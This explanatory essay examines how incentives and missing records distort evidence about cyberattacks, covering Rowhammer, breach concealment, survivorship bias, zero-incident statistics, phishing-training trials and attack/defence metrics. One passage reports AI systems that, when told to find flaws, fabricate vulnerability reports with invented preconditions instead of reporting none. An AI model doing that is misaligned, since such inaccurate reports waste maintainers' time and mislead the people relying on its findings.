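In a piece whose title begins "Security at someone else's expense", Antipov describes a new default setting for some computers with AMD processors. It can slow their memory and make manually tuned machines unstable, even if nobody attacks them. Phoenix's inventors measured an 8.4 per cent loss of performance, but with a different protection from AMD's. Waiting for the first victim would still be risky because, as the inventors told The Hacker News (2025), memory chips already in use cannot be updated and "will remain vulnerable for many years". A setting that careful users can reverse is a reasonable response to an attack that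 is proven but unused, though a large security budget for an ordinary company would not be.

### What gets published

Rowhammer researchers have themselves documented how laboratory work can make an attack look more dangerous than it is. Heckel and colleagues reviewed 48 experiments in 32 papers on Rowhammer attacks and found problems including small samples, unrealistic situations, and attackers with more power than real ones would have. The FLIPPYRAM study was partly an answer to these criticisms.

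Academic rewards may encourage research on attacks. In *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, Zhang (2026) counted the papers cited by 16 literature reviews on attacking and protecting AI systems, and found 644 on attacks and 518 on defence. The gap was wider in security conferences and journals (189 to 90) than in AI ones (332 to 297). Both groups of papers covered the same subject, so Zhang suspects that peer reviewers in security prefer attacks.

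The count does not prove this. It covers only AI security papers that reviews chose to cite. Several of the reviews were about particular kinds of attack, so they cited more attack papers. Nobody counted the papers that conferences rejected, and researchers may send attacks to security conferences and defences to AI ones. Companies also keep many defences secret, as Zhang acknowledges.

Zhang attributes the preference to the different standards that attack and defence papers must meet. To publish an attack, a researcher needs to break only one version of one system, often under favourable conditions. Reviewers expect a defence to work on many systems and against attackers who adapt to it, without making the systems slow or less useful. Schell's remark about the one remaining hole describes a similar imbalance, which here affects researchers' chances of promotion. Some of the surplus of attack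 papers may therefore exist because defending is hard, so the surplus is poor evidence that the difficulty is imaginary.

Practitioners describe similar rewards. *Making defense as rewarding as offense*, from the security consultancy NCC Group, lists what successful attackers gain, including the respect of their peers, international travel and, for those at the top, life-changing payments. An attacker hired for a test can "smash the doors in, get the prize and walk away a hero", while defenders struggle with office politics and budgets. NCC Group also observes that most organisations are compromised through a deceptive email or an unpatched machine, not the sophisticated techniques that dominate conferences.

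Security companies also publish reports on the attackers they track. These reports are a main source for scholars and journalists, but they also serve as advertising. Maschmeyer, Ronald Deibert and Jon Lindsay examined hundreds of them for *A Tale of Two Cybers* (2020) and found that companies concentrated on sophisticated attacks against prominent victims, who can afford protection. Only about one company report in eight discussed an attack aimed at civil society, such as human rights groups. Anyone can check that count, though Deibert has an interest in the question too, because he directs a research centre that investigates attacks on such groups.

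This is the best evidence that money distorts what the public learns about attacks. It only partly supports lc, because the same commercial motive leads the reports to give too much attention to spies who break into governments and large companies, and too little to those who break into the phones of dissidents.

### Reasons to keep quiet

Many people gain by making attacks seem rarer or less serious than they are. A company that admits to a break-in may face lawsuits, fines and the loss of customers. In 2016 intruders copied the details of 57 million Uber customers and drivers. The company paid them $100,000, disguised as a reward for reporting a flaw, and did not tell the public until a year later. An American jury convicted its former head of security in 2022 for his part in concealing the break-in.

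Software makers have reason to describe flaws in their products vaguely. In *Oh, what people would do with my knife?*, Al Alsadi, Kustosch and colleagues interviewed 16 people who write proofs of concept. One complained that "some vendors don't admit what the patch does". Another compares the old and new versions of a program to work out what the maker fixed. Skilled attackers can do this too, so a vague notice mainly misleads the owners of affected computers, who see no reason to install the patch quickly.

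Makers can also discourage people from reporting flaws. *AMD denies researcher a $10,000 bug bounty after fixing critical auto-updater vulnerability* (Ferreira, June 2026) describes a flaw that AMD took 124 days to patch. A bug bounty is a payment for reporting a flaw, and researchers who expect makers to refuse it may look for another buyer. One of Al Alsadi's interviewees used to sell his proofs of concept. He also once kept a flaw in Facebook's chat to himself and used it for about two months, until the company fixed it.

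Intelligence agencies are among the buyers of such flaws, and they want them kept secret for the reasons Anderson gave. The American National Security Agency used one flaw in Windows for years and told Microsoft only after somebody had stolen the agency's exploit. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017. Two months later a worm called WannaCry used the stolen exploit to lock computers around the world, including many in British hospitals.

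Nobody has measured whether the motives to exaggerate are stronger than the motives to conceal. Either way, they don't cancel out, because researchers and salespeople exaggerate what attackers could do, while victims conceal what attackers have done. The public can therefore hear too much about techniques such as Rowhammer and too little about recent thefts of payroll records.

### How much a motive proves

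A motive to exaggerate does not show that a claim is false. It only makes the claim weaker evidence. Suppose that a certain danger is as likely as not to be real. An impartial specialist would warn about 90 per cent of real dangers and 10 per cent of imaginary ones, so a warning from that specialist raises the probability from 50 to 90 per cent. A specialist who profits from alarm warns about 90 per cent of real dangers and 60 per cent of imaginary ones. After that specialist's warning the probability is

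(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.6.

The specialist's profit motive removes most of the warning's value as evidence, but the warning still makes it more probable that the danger is real. It would be evidence against the danger only if the specialist were more likely to warn about a danger when it was imaginary than when it was real, which is hard to believe.

The same arithmetic shows why it matters when people speak against their interests. If the alarmist says nothing, the probability falls to 20 per cent. Daniel Gruss helped to develop some of the best-known Rowhammer attacks and also co-wrote the 2025 paper that stresses the lack of real victims. His testimony on that point is stronger evidence than a sceptical outsider's.

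Sceptics can check much of the case for the attacker's advantage without trusting specialists. They can count the flaws in OpenBSD or Chrome again and redo Anderson's calculations about Paddy and Brian. lc's arguments are a good reason to distrust predictions and expert consensus where no such evidence exists, but they give little reason to doubt a count of flaws or a working attack.

### Proof of concept, or leave

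The security trade discourages empty warnings with a rude slogan, "POC or GTFO" (produce a proof of concept or get out), from which lc's essay takes its title. Someone who discovers a flaw earns no respect, however persuasive the argument for it, until somebody has made the attack work, preferably on a real product and at least on a toy program.

lc illustrates the benefit with two imaginary conversations about fingerd, a program of the 1980s that told people who was using a computer. (The Morris worm really did spread through a flaw in it.) In the first, a guest who once heard about memory errors at a party warns fingerd's programmer that the language C makes them easy to commit. The two agree on a defence that sounds sensible. But neither knows how the computer arranges a program in memory, so they protect fingerd against an attack that would normally be impossible and leave it open to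 one that works.

In the second conversation, the programmer demands a proof of concept. The guest takes eight weeks to build one and discovers that the original idea was wrong and the real problem is worse. They can now ask whether a proposed defence would have stopped the example. They choose one that would have stopped it, but Morris finds a way around it, so the internet still goes down.

lc admits that this is a modest success. The demonstration corrected the facts, but the guest and the programmer still lacked what specialists call a security mindset, the habit of asking how a system could be made to fail, not how it is meant to work. Someone with that habit would have changed the language or the compiler so that nobody could make the mistake at all, as Google did for much of Android's new code by using Rust. A proof of concept can settle whether a flaw is real, but it also tempts people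 to fix only the example in front of them.

The slogan has become more useful since people began using AI to look for flaws. In *Fabricated conditions in AI security reports*, a developer describes reports that assume the attacker has already broken in and then present the consequences as a new flaw. One described what could happen if somebody stole the secret key that protects a website's cookies. Another's proof of concept called an internal part of the program directly, skipping the checks that normally protect it. The developer thinks an AI system told to find flaws in sound software will invent one rather than report that it found none. Such a system resembles lc's beginner, but it can write a hundred reports a day.

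Bounties make the problem worse. The maintainers of curl, a free program that a vast number of other programs use to transfer data, stopped paying them in January 2026. In earlier years more than 15 per cent of the reports they received described real vulnerabilities, but in 2025 the figure fell below 5 per cent. If checking a false report takes two hours, the time wasted per real flaw rises from about 11 hours to 38. But a sender who spends ten minutes generating a report with a one in 20 chance of winning a $1,000 bounty earns $50 on average.

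Requiring a proof of concept moves some of this work back to the sender, but only if somebody runs the proof under realistic conditions. The developer who complained about fabricated conditions asks for a demonstration of the entire attack chain. Most Rowhammer papers would not meet that standard as warnings to an ordinary company, though they would still count as proof that the effect is real.

### What the demand costs

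Attackers can also use the working exploits that specialists write. Al Alsadi and colleagues cite an early estimate that attackers took an average of 67 minutes to start using a newly published proof of concept, and a more recent case that took 22 minutes, though a single case does not show that the average has fallen. One of their interviewees stopped writing exploits for a time after one of his "ended up in the wrong hands" and several organisations suffered. Another waits a year or two before publishing. A third rarely gives his real code even to the software's maker, because he has heard of such code appearing online a few days later. An interviewee who compared his exploits to knives said that the maker is not responsible for how others use them, though he evidently still wondered about this.

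The demand for proof also favours people with time and equipment. A volunteer who notices a dangerous piece of code may not have eight weeks to prove that it is dangerous, while a criminal or an intelligence agency does. As the tiger teams showed, a failed attempt does not prove that a flaw is harmless, so a maker who ignores every undemonstrated flaw will ignore some real ones. In the 1990s the Boston hacker group L0pht used the motto "Making the theoretical practical" in response to a remark, attributed to Microsoft, that a vulnerability was "completely theoretical".

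The most serious example may be MD5, a method of calculating hashes. Browsers relied on it to check the certificates that prove a website's identity. In 2004 Chinese researchers produced pairs of different files with the same MD5 hash, which should have been practically impossible, and cryptographers advised everyone to stop using it. Some companies that issue certificates kept using it because nobody had forged a useful certificate. In December 2008 researchers forged one that would have let them impersonate any secure website. The main company affected stopped using MD5 for new certificates almost immediately.

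Other uses of MD5 continued even after that demonstration. In 2012 investigators discovered Flame, a spying program that had used the same weakness to pass itself off as an update from Microsoft. By then it had been stealing files in the Middle East for at least two years.

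## How do missing records distort the evidence?

A list of known attacks drawn up in 2011 would have left out Flame, which nobody had yet noticed, and nearly every attack that failed. Most evidence about computer security comes from records with both gaps. Leaving out undetected attacks makes defenders look stronger than they are, while leaving out failed attacks makes them look weaker.

### A hundred and twenty files

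If 2 per cent of 10,000 organisations suffered a serious breach in a given year, there would be 200 breaches. If the victims noticed 60 per cent of them, an investigator who collected every known case would have 120 files. Those files would omit the 80 unnoticed breaches and the 9,800 organisations that had no serious breach.

The 2 per cent figure is invented but realistic. *The County Fair Cyber Loss Distribution* (Woods, Moore and Simpson, 2021) uses the prices insurers charge to estimate that a retailer with sales of $50 million has a 2.3 per cent chance each year of a liability loss between $100,000 and $10 million. Insurers partly guess when they set prices, so the estimate is only a rough check.

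The 120 files are good evidence of how intruders got in, how far they went and what finally gave them away. But they can't be used to estimate how often defence fails, because it failed in every one of them. Concluding from them that defence is hopeless would be survivorship bias, the error of judging from cases that passed a filter. Here the survivors are the attacks. The filter mostly removes attacks that failed, that nobody tried or that did no harm, and so left little or no record. lc's complaint that nobody remembers the quiet years is about the same filter.

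Suppose that 9,000 of the 10,000 organisations own a certain security product, and that 96 of the 120 victims are among them. The known breach rate is then 1.1 per cent for owners (96 of 9,000) and 2.4 per cent for non-owners (24 of 1,000), so the owners' rate is less than half that of non-owners. Nobody could discover this from the victims' files alone. A journalist using those files could truthfully write that 80 per cent of breached companies had bought the product, and readers would conclude that it was useless.

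The files are also skewed as evidence of how attacks work, because ransomware gangs make themselves known and thieves who copy documents do not. Suppose that 100 of the 200 breaches were ransomware attacks, and the victims noticed them all, while the other 100 were quiet thefts, and the victims noticed 20. Ransomware would then make up 83 per cent of the files but only half of the breaches.

Real collections are much larger but have the same gaps. Cyentia Institute's *IRIS 2025* draws on a database of over 150,000 incidents, compiled from breach disclosures, company filings, lawsuits and freedom-of-information requests. The database contains only failures that became public. Woods and Böhme, in *SoK*, a review of attempts to measure cyber risk, warn that "focusing on harms alone breeds fatalism".

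### Attacks that nobody saw

If the investigator knows that there are 10,000 organisations, the 120 files imply a breach rate of 1.2 per cent, which is too low. Calculating the rate this way makes defence look better than it is, although reading the same files one by one makes it look hopeless. The size of the error depends on the share of breaches that victims notice. If they notice 30 per cent instead of 60, the 120 files represent 400 breaches, and if they notice 10 per cent, the files represent 1,200.

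Spying is the extreme case because, as Schell noted, a successful spy leaves no trace. In Anderson's example of the American agency that keeps a flaw in Windows secret, the agency's head will get credit for successful operations against foreigners, while successful foreign operations against American targets will probably "remain unknown" to the head's superiors.

Suppose the agency uses the flaw in ten successful operations abroad and foreign spies use it in ten at home, two of which are discovered. The agency's superiors will know about all ten of its own operations but only two of the foreign ones. They will think keeping the flaw open has served the country well, when closing it might have been better. The officials with the most secret information about attacks can therefore have a badly distorted view of defence.

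Some breaches are missing because victims don't report them. In 2022 the FBI secretly entered the systems of Hive, a ransomware gang, and could see whom it had attacked. Only about 20 per cent of the victims had reported anything to law enforcement, although ransomware victims almost always know they have been attacked. Other breaches are missing because the reports arrive late, which makes recent years appear to have fewer incidents than they did. *Time dynamics of cyber risk* (Eling, Ibragimov and Ning, 2022) combined three large collections of losses and corrected for this delay. After the correction, the number of incidents rose faster than the original data had suggested.

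Failed attacks are even less likely to become known. Criminals fooled three Cloudflare employees but were stopped by the company's login keys, and outsiders know this only because Cloudflare chose to publish the story. A firm whose filter deletes a malicious email before anyone reads it may not know that an attack took place. Nobody therefore knows what fraction of attacks succeed, and any estimate could be too high or too low by an unknown amount.

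### Why precautions accumulate

In *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, Cormac Herley (2016) argues that these gaps also affect what security specialists can learn from experience. His four-step argument starts from the fact that people can observe a failure but cannot observe security.

1. A break-in shows that a system was insecure. A year without one does not show that the system is secure, because the break-in may simply not have happened yet.
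2. Nobody can therefore point to a system and know that it is secure.
3. Suppose that someone calls a certain precaution necessary for security. To refute this, a critic would have to produce a system that is secure without the precaution.
4. Since nobody can identify a secure system, the critic can never do so. The claim is safe from refutation whether or not it is true.

The opposite claim, that a precaution is *sufficient*, is easy to refute, because one successful attack on a system that has the precaution disproves it. Experience can therefore show specialists that they need more precautions but never that they need fewer.

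Herley's main example is passwords. He had used a password of six lower-case letters at a large online shop for 15 years without incident. Anyone who believes that a safe password needs at least eight characters, with capitals and symbols, can answer that he has been lucky so far, and could still say so after 50 years. Herley looked for evidence that the usual rules lead to better outcomes and found none. One American agency called its advice "tips", and a well-known volunteer project called its own "best practices".

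Precautions that are reasonable individually can be impossible to follow together. Users are supposed to choose a strong random password for every account and never write any down. Someone with 100 accounts and passwords of 40 random bits each would have to memorise 4,000 bits, plus about 525 more to remember which password belongs to which account. Herley compares this to learning the first 1,362 places of pi. Users have to ignore some of the advice, but specialists cannot tell them which part. In one survey Herley cites, 231 experts disagreed widely about which recommendations mattered most.

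Supporters of the rules might fall back on claiming that they are helpful rather than necessary. That seems easier to test by comparing people who follow a rule with people who don't, but the rule may still help even if both groups fare equally well. It may be like a lifeboat, which makes no difference to passengers until the ship sinks. Attackers may also be using an easier route for now, or the attack may be so rare that only a study of millions of people could detect the difference. Each of these explanations is sometimes correct, so finding no difference doesn't settle whether the rule helps.

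Mathematical proofs have the same problem, because each one rests on assumptions about what attackers can and cannot do. If mathematicians underestimate what attackers can do, a successful attack will reveal the mistake, as happened with the processors that leaked secrets through timing, but nothing will ever reveal an overestimate. The memory setting that slows some AMD computers to protect them from Rowhammer could be an unnecessary precaution of this kind, and no number of years without a victim would prove it.

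Herley's logic is sound, but careful specialists can avoid making claims in the form it applies to. The rule that people must change their passwords every few months shows how. In his slides *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims*, Herley quotes a computer scientist's best guess at where the rule came from. Some military contractors had apparently estimated that their mainframe would need several months to try every possible password. The rule remained in use long after the mainframe was gone. In a 2017 IEEE interview, *Cormac Herley Rethinks How We Measure Cybercrime’s Impact and Cybersecurity’s Effectiveness*, he complained that it had taken decades to discover that much of the advice on passwords was wrong.

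People did discover it, though, by asking the narrower question of whether a forced change locks out a thief who already has the old password. In 2010 researchers at the University of North Carolina tested this on old passwords from more than 7,700 accounts. They could work out at least 41 per cent of the passwords they attacked from an earlier one within seconds, because many people change only a digit or two. In 2017 the American standards agency NIST advised organisations to stop forcing regular changes. Herley recommends this remedy of stating the conditions under which a precaution should make a visible difference and then looking for that difference.

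The claim that attackers have the advantage needs the same treatment. No one can refute "a determined attacker will always get in eventually" unless it comes with a time limit.

### What 300 quiet years can show

With a time limit, the absence of breaches becomes evidence. Suppose that 100 similar organisations go three years without a breach, which makes 300 organisation-years. If the chance of a breach were p per organisation per year, and each year were independent of the others, the chance of seeing none would be (1 − p)^300. That chance falls to 5 per cent when

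(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 0.01.

If the true rate were above about 1 per cent a year, a run this long with no events would happen less than one time in 20. Statisticians say that the rate is below 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. Dividing three by the number of observations gives roughly the same limit. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this shortcut to surgeons reporting series of operations without a death.

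The claim that organisations like these suffer a breach in 5 per cent of years can now be tested. At that rate, the chance of 300 years without a breach would be about one in five million. Herley's 15 years with a short password are much weaker evidence, because they show only that the yearly risk was below about 18 per cent, which few people would have doubted.

Unnoticed breaches weaken the result. If the organisations notice only half of their breaches, a true rate of 2 per cent produces noticed breaches at a rate of 1 per cent, so 300 quiet years show only that the true rate is below about 2 per cent. If they notice one in ten, the limit rises to 10 per cent. The share of espionage breaches that victims notice is unknown and may be lower still, so a clean record is very weak evidence that few have occurred.

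The upper limit is also not an estimate of the breach rate. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) warn that people who use the limit out of caution can make worse decisions, and advise them to use what they already know. Suppose an owner's earlier knowledge of similar firms is equivalent to 100 organisation-years with two breaches. Adding the 300 years without a breach gives two breaches in 400 organisation-years, or 0.5 per cent a year. An owner who budgeted for 1 per cent would prepare for twice as many breaches as the combined evidence supports.

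O'Reilly's *Statistics for Business* notes that this arithmetic requires independent events and a constant probability. Computer security often violates both conditions. If the 100 organisations all use the same payroll supplier, a break-in there could expose all of them on the same day. Their 300 organisation-years then provide only as much evidence about that danger as three years of one supplier's history.

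The largest disasters are shared in this way, and they are rare. Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, studied insurance claims from 2020 to 2024. Using an AI model, they found more than 150 events that had hit at least two organisations. They call the four that cost at least $1 billion "cats" and the rest "kittens". The sizes fitted a power law, in which each tenfold increase in size makes an event rarer by the same factor, here between five and seven.

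An event 100 times as large as the largest in the data should therefore be 25 to 49 times as rare. If the largest comes about once in five years, the larger one comes once in 125 to 245 years. Henderson and colleagues put it at once in 206 years, with a loss of between $100 billion and $250 billion. That averages roughly $0.5 billion to $1.2 billion a year, but a five-year record would have only a 2.4 per cent chance of including such an event, so its absence is very weak evidence against the danger.

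The estimate is better than a guess based on quiet years, but it relies on unprecedented disasters following the same pattern as the small events of 2020 to 2024, five mostly peaceful years. A major war could produce attacks unlike any in the insurance claims from that period. The team also ranked events by the number of victims who claimed, because it could not determine the full losses from insurers' payments.

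The other condition, that the probability stays constant, fails when attackers adapt. Three hundred quiet years may mean only that other targets were easier. If those targets improve their defences, the attackers will move on to the organisations that used to be safe. An organisation can also change the probability itself. If its owner sees the clean record and cancels night-time monitoring as a waste of money, the organisation no longer has the system that produced the record.

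### One answer worth ten billion dollars

Victims do not report everything, so researchers often survey them, but this introduces a different error that usually makes crime look worse than it is. *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) gives the example of a survey of 1,000 people used to represent a population of 200 million. Each answer is multiplied by 200,000, so one person who claims to have lost $50,000 adds $10 billion to the national total.

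In 2006 the US Federal Trade Commission surveyed almost 5,000 people about identity theft and estimated the total loss at $15.6 billion. It excluded two answers, one of them a claimed loss of $999,999 through "theft of intellectual property". Including them would have raised the estimate by $37.3 billion. The commission's estimates for 2004 and 2008 were $47 billion and $54 billion. Unless identity theft fell sharply in 2006 and then recovered, the method cannot measure it.

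The errors do not cancel out, because nobody can report a loss below zero. A person who lost $500 can understate the loss by at most $500 but overstate it by any amount. Florêncio and Herley compare this with surveys of sexual behaviour, in which men report three to nine times as many opposite-sex partners as women do. In a closed population with equal numbers of men and women, the two averages must match. Most of the gap comes from a few men who claim 100 partners or more. Crime surveys have no second group whose answers could reveal the exaggeration.

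Victims may also be more willing than other organisations to answer a survey. Suppose researchers survey the 10,000 organisations in the earlier example, and all 200 victims know they were breached. If half of the victims reply but only a tenth of the others do, the researchers receive 100 replies from victims and 980 from everyone else. They conclude that 9.3 per cent of organisations suffered a breach, when the true figure is 2 per cent.

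These distortions are worse for rare crimes. If 1 per cent of people are victims and 1 per cent falsely claim to be, about half of the reported cases may be false. One survey of 4,000 people found so few phishing victims that its estimate of their losses was based on about three of them.

Florêncio and Herley concluded that "no faith whatever" can be placed in the surveys they examined. Both worked for Microsoft, which has an interest in cybercrime looking small, but anyone can check their calculations. Herley told an IEEE interviewer that the published totals might be wrong by more than a factor of 100. He added that cybercrime still matters, since much of the harm is time and effort that nobody puts a price on. Surveys that ask yes-or-no questions about common events avoid the worst of the problem, because no single answer can outweigh a thousand others.

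### Who counts the quiet years?

Insurers count all their customers, including those to whom nothing happened. Coalition, which sells cyber insurance, had more than 100,000 policyholders and a claims rate of 1.54 per cent in 2025, according to Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Claims Frequency Rises but Severity Falls as Businesses Improve Defensive Posture* (2026). The rate was 1.21 per cent for businesses with revenue under $25 million and 5.72 per cent for those with more than $100 million, which fits Herley's view that attackers who choose their victims prefer rich ones.

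Insurance claims provide some of the best figures on how often ordinary companies come to harm, but they have gaps. Insurance covers only 1 to 10 per cent of total cyber losses, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026). Insurers turn away some of the worst-defended applicants, customers rarely claim for small losses, and companies cannot claim for spying they have not noticed.

A company with reliable figures may still advertise with less reliable ones. Coalition's *5 Essential Insights From Our 2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026) opens by stating, without a source, that businesses are twice as likely to have an incident as they were five years ago. That would mean growth of about 15 per cent a year, whereas Coalition's own claims rate rose by 3 per cent in 2025. Both figures could be true of different companies and years, but only the claims rate comes with a count of the customers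 who had no incident.

Counting the years without incidents also lets researchers compare precautions. Woods and Seymour (2024), in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy*, reviewed 18 studies that linked companies' defences to real outcomes. Eleven came from industry, where insurers and security firms could see which organisations had suffered incidents, while academics often had only public reports. The review found that reducing the number of systems exposed to attack was the most effective measure, followed by prompt patching. In one insurer's data, customers who ran software that its maker no longer supported were 3.69 times as likely to make a claim.

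Studies of a second login step, such as a code sent to a phone, gave confusing results. A study of Microsoft accounts found that the step cut the risk of a takeover by 99 per cent. The insurance broker Marsh compared whole organisations and found it the least effective of 11 measures. This may be because many companies protect most accounts but forget a few, or because Marsh's large clients attract more skilled attackers. Another study found that 69 per cent of ransomware victims with the second step paid the ransom, compared with 81 per cent of those without it, even though the step doesn't help a company recover its files. Companies with the second step are probably better run in other ways, such as keeping backups.

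Counting incidents that didn't happen is not enough to show whether a precaution works if the organisations that take it differ from those that don't. Large companies usually spend more on security, and those insured by Coalition also made claims nearly five times as often as smaller ones, but that doesn't mean the spending caused the claims.

Decoy systems can record attacks that do no harm. They have no legitimate users, so nearly every login attempt is malicious, and the operator sees both failed and successful attempts. VulnCheck's decoys revealed the first attempts to exploit the NGINX flaw. Decoys are good at catching programs that attack every machine they can find, but an attacker targeting one particular bank has no reason to visit them.

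American law requires healthcare organisations to report breaches that affect 500 or more people, and the health department listed over 725 of these for 2023. Such a law reveals breaches that victims would have liked to hide, but not those they failed to notice. Calculating a breach rate also requires knowing how many organisations had nothing to report.

### A trial in a hospital

Researchers can avoid most of these problems by choosing at random who receives a precaution and recording what happens to everyone. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports such a trial of a very common precaution. Many employers send their staff harmless imitations of phishing emails, and anyone who clicks on the link lands on a page of advice. The trial covered 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre, over eight months in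 2023.

The hospital divided its staff at random into five groups of about 3,950 and sent every employee one of ten emails each month. In four of the groups, employees who clicked got training, with a different kind for each group. In the fifth, they got only an ordinary error page. The researchers recorded those who did not click as well as those who did.

Training reduced the share of people who clicked by an average of 1.7 percentage points. The choice of email mattered far more. 30.8 per cent of recipients clicked on a message about holiday policy, compared with 1.8 per cent for one about their Outlook password. An employer with no untrained group for comparison could send the holiday email in January and the password email in June, and wrongly credit training for the 94 per cent fall in clicks.

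The effect was small partly because few people took in the advice. More than half of the visits to the training page ended within ten seconds. Employees who completed an interactive lesson were 19 per cent less likely to click on a later email, but they chose to finish it and were not randomly assigned to do so, which means they may have been more careful to begin with.

The usual records can mislead when training is not assigned at random. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analysed 192,840 test phishing emails that an American university had sent to its staff. Those who clicked on one email, and therefore saw the training page, clicked on the next 20 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for those who had not clicked. Only people who had already fallen for a fake email got the training, so the difference does not show that training doubled the risk.

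After adjusting for lasting differences between employees, Hydari and colleagues estimated that a click and the training that followed raised the chance of another click by between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points, compared with a raw gap of almost 11. These estimates don't show that the training did harm, because everyone at this university who clicked was offered it. The hospital study had the missing comparison group, people who clicked and saw an error page instead of training.

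The hospital trial also measured how well a persistent attacker might do. A typical email fooled about 10 per cent of the staff, but after eight months 56 per cent had clicked at least once. Eight independent emails with a 10 per cent success rate would fool almost the same share, 57 per cent, so someone who avoids the first few fakes is not safe from the next one.

This supports the attacker's side on first entry, but a click alone is not a breach. The hospital had switched off the filters that might have stopped these emails. At the university, 12 per cent of test emails led to a click, but only 3 per cent of those that asked for a password led to someone giving one.

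A similar trial could use breaches as the outcome, but it would need more than one hospital. If a precaution halved the yearly breach rate from 2 to 1 per cent, researchers would need about 2,300 organisations with it and 2,300 without it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference within a year. If victims noticed only 60 per cent of breaches, each group would need about 3,900. An insurer with 100,000 customers has enough customers for such a trial.

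## What do the measurements show about who is gaining?

A trial can show whether one precaution works, but nobody can run one on the whole internet. To learn whether attackers as a group are gaining on defenders, researchers have to track how the figures that companies and governments already publish change from year to year. In July 2025 Healey and Jain proposed a way to do this, as part of a Columbia University project. In *Measuring the Attack/Defense Balance*, Schneier (2025) welcomed the work because people kept asking him who was winning and he had only ever had a "hand-wavy answer".

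Healey and Jain concluded that defenders are doing better than most people think, but that the harm from attacks keeps growing. Most of their sources have since published another year of figures, which make the first conclusion look less certain.

### How more zero-days can be good news

Google counted 97 zero-days that attackers used in 2023, over 50 per cent more than in 2022. A rise can mean that attackers are gaining, but it can also mean that defenders have closed easier routes, because attackers don't need a zero-day when a stolen password or an old, unpatched flaw will get them in. Investigators may also have become better at noticing zero-days.

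Suppose that attackers run 40 operations in a year, that each needs two zero-days, and that investigators discover half of the flaws used. The published count is 40. A few years later, better protection forces attackers to use three zero-days per operation. They can afford only 30 operations, and investigators now discover two-thirds of the flaws. The count is

30 × 3 × 2/3 = 60.

Attacks have fallen by a quarter, and the headline number has risen by half.

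Something like this seems to have happened with phones. In *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Google's latest count, Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) found 15 zero-days in phone systems in 2025, up from nine the year before. They attribute the rise partly to attacks that chained three or more flaws, and partly to researchers recovering whole chains where they used to find only pieces. Browser flaws fell to less than a tenth of all zero-days, which suggests that browser makers' defences work, although the team thinks attackers have also become better at hiding. Across all products, Google now counts 100 zero-days for 2023, 78 for 2024 and 90 for 2025, but these totals don't show who is gaining.

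Healey and Jain propose stating what one would expect to see if defenders were gaining, then checking whether several sources agree. They sort the signs into threat (what attackers do and earn), vulnerability (how many openings they have) and consequence (how much harm they cause). The table shows some of these signs with the figures they had in 2025.

| Area | Expected if defenders are gaining | Figures in July 2025 |
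|---|---|---|
| Threat | Defenders find intruders sooner | Over 400 days in 2011, about a dozen now |
| Threat | Attackers have to use new flaws quickly | 63 days after disclosure in 2018, five in 2023 |
| Threat | Criminals earn less | Ransom revenue down 35% in 2024 |
| Vulnerability | Software has fewer common flaws | 32% of scanned applications had none in 2020, 52% in 2025 |
| Vulnerability | Hired testers find fewer serious flaws | 20% of findings were serious, now 11% |
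| Consequence | Incidents become rarer | 6.5 times as many per quarter as in 2008 |
| Consequence | Losses shrink | Median loss 15.2 times as large as in 2008 |

In earlier slides, Healey and colleagues conceded that many of these signs are ambiguous on their own and that rigour might never be possible. They hoped agreement between different sources would make up for this.

### Finding intruders sooner

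Healey (2024), in *Measuring Policy Effectiveness of Cyber Defensibility and Deterrence*, called detection time perhaps the best available indicator and wrote of the contest between hiding and finding, "Attackers are losing." The longest series of detection times comes from Mandiant, a Google-owned company that investigates break-ins. In its cases, the median time between an intruder's arrival and discovery fell from over 400 days in 2011 to 146 in 2015 and 10 in 2023, according to Fixed Intel. It then rose to 11 days in 2024 and 14 in 2025.

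A median like this can change without anyone getting better or worse at detection. Suppose that victims discover ransomware after five days and spies after 200 days. The median is 200 days if a quarter of the cases are ransomware, but five days if three-quarters are. Ransomware did become much more common over this period, and its victims often learn of the intrusion from the attackers, as happened in 44 per cent of ransomware cases according to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026).

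Healey and Jain checked for this and found that the improvement remains when ransomware cases are excluded. Verizon and SecureWorks also reported large falls, though IBM found a much smaller one. The long-term improvement is therefore probably real, but the most careful intruders still stay for months. Mandiant's median in 2025 was 122 days both for espionage and for North Koreans who get themselves hired as remote IT staff. Intruders using Brickstorm, a spying program that hides in network equipment where security software cannot run, stayed for an average of 393 days, about as long as a typical intruder in 2011.

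The recent rise in the median from 11 to 14 days may also come from a change in the mix of cases. Spies made up 16 per cent of the groups that Mandiant observed in 2025, twice the share of the year before. Better detection can even raise the median, because a spy who has been inside a network for two years enters the data only when somebody finds them. Mandiant's other measure improved, as the share of victims who found the first evidence themselves rose from 43 to 52 per cent.

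Whether 14 days is fast enough depends on how quickly the attackers work. Many gangs that break in pass the access to another gang, which carries out the extortion. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that the median time before this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first gang now often installs the second gang's tools during the break-in. Defenders can no longer count on having time to deal with a minor alarm before the second gang gets access.

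### Harder ways in

Another sign of progress in the framework would be attackers having to switch from easy methods, such as logging in with a stolen password, to harder ones, such as exploiting a vulnerability. By that standard, the latest figures look good for defenders. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), which covers more than 22,000 breaches, found that attackers got in by exploiting a vulnerability in 31 per cent of cases and by using stolen credentials, previously the most common route, in 13 per cent.

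But attackers would also exploit more vulnerabilities if doing so had become easier, which would be bad for defenders. The shares are consistent with both explanations. Exploitation is also not rising in every source. *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026), by Coveware, a firm that helps extortion victims, reports that exploitation declined among the firm's cases in the second quarter of 2026 and that phishing and other forms of deception became the most common methods again.

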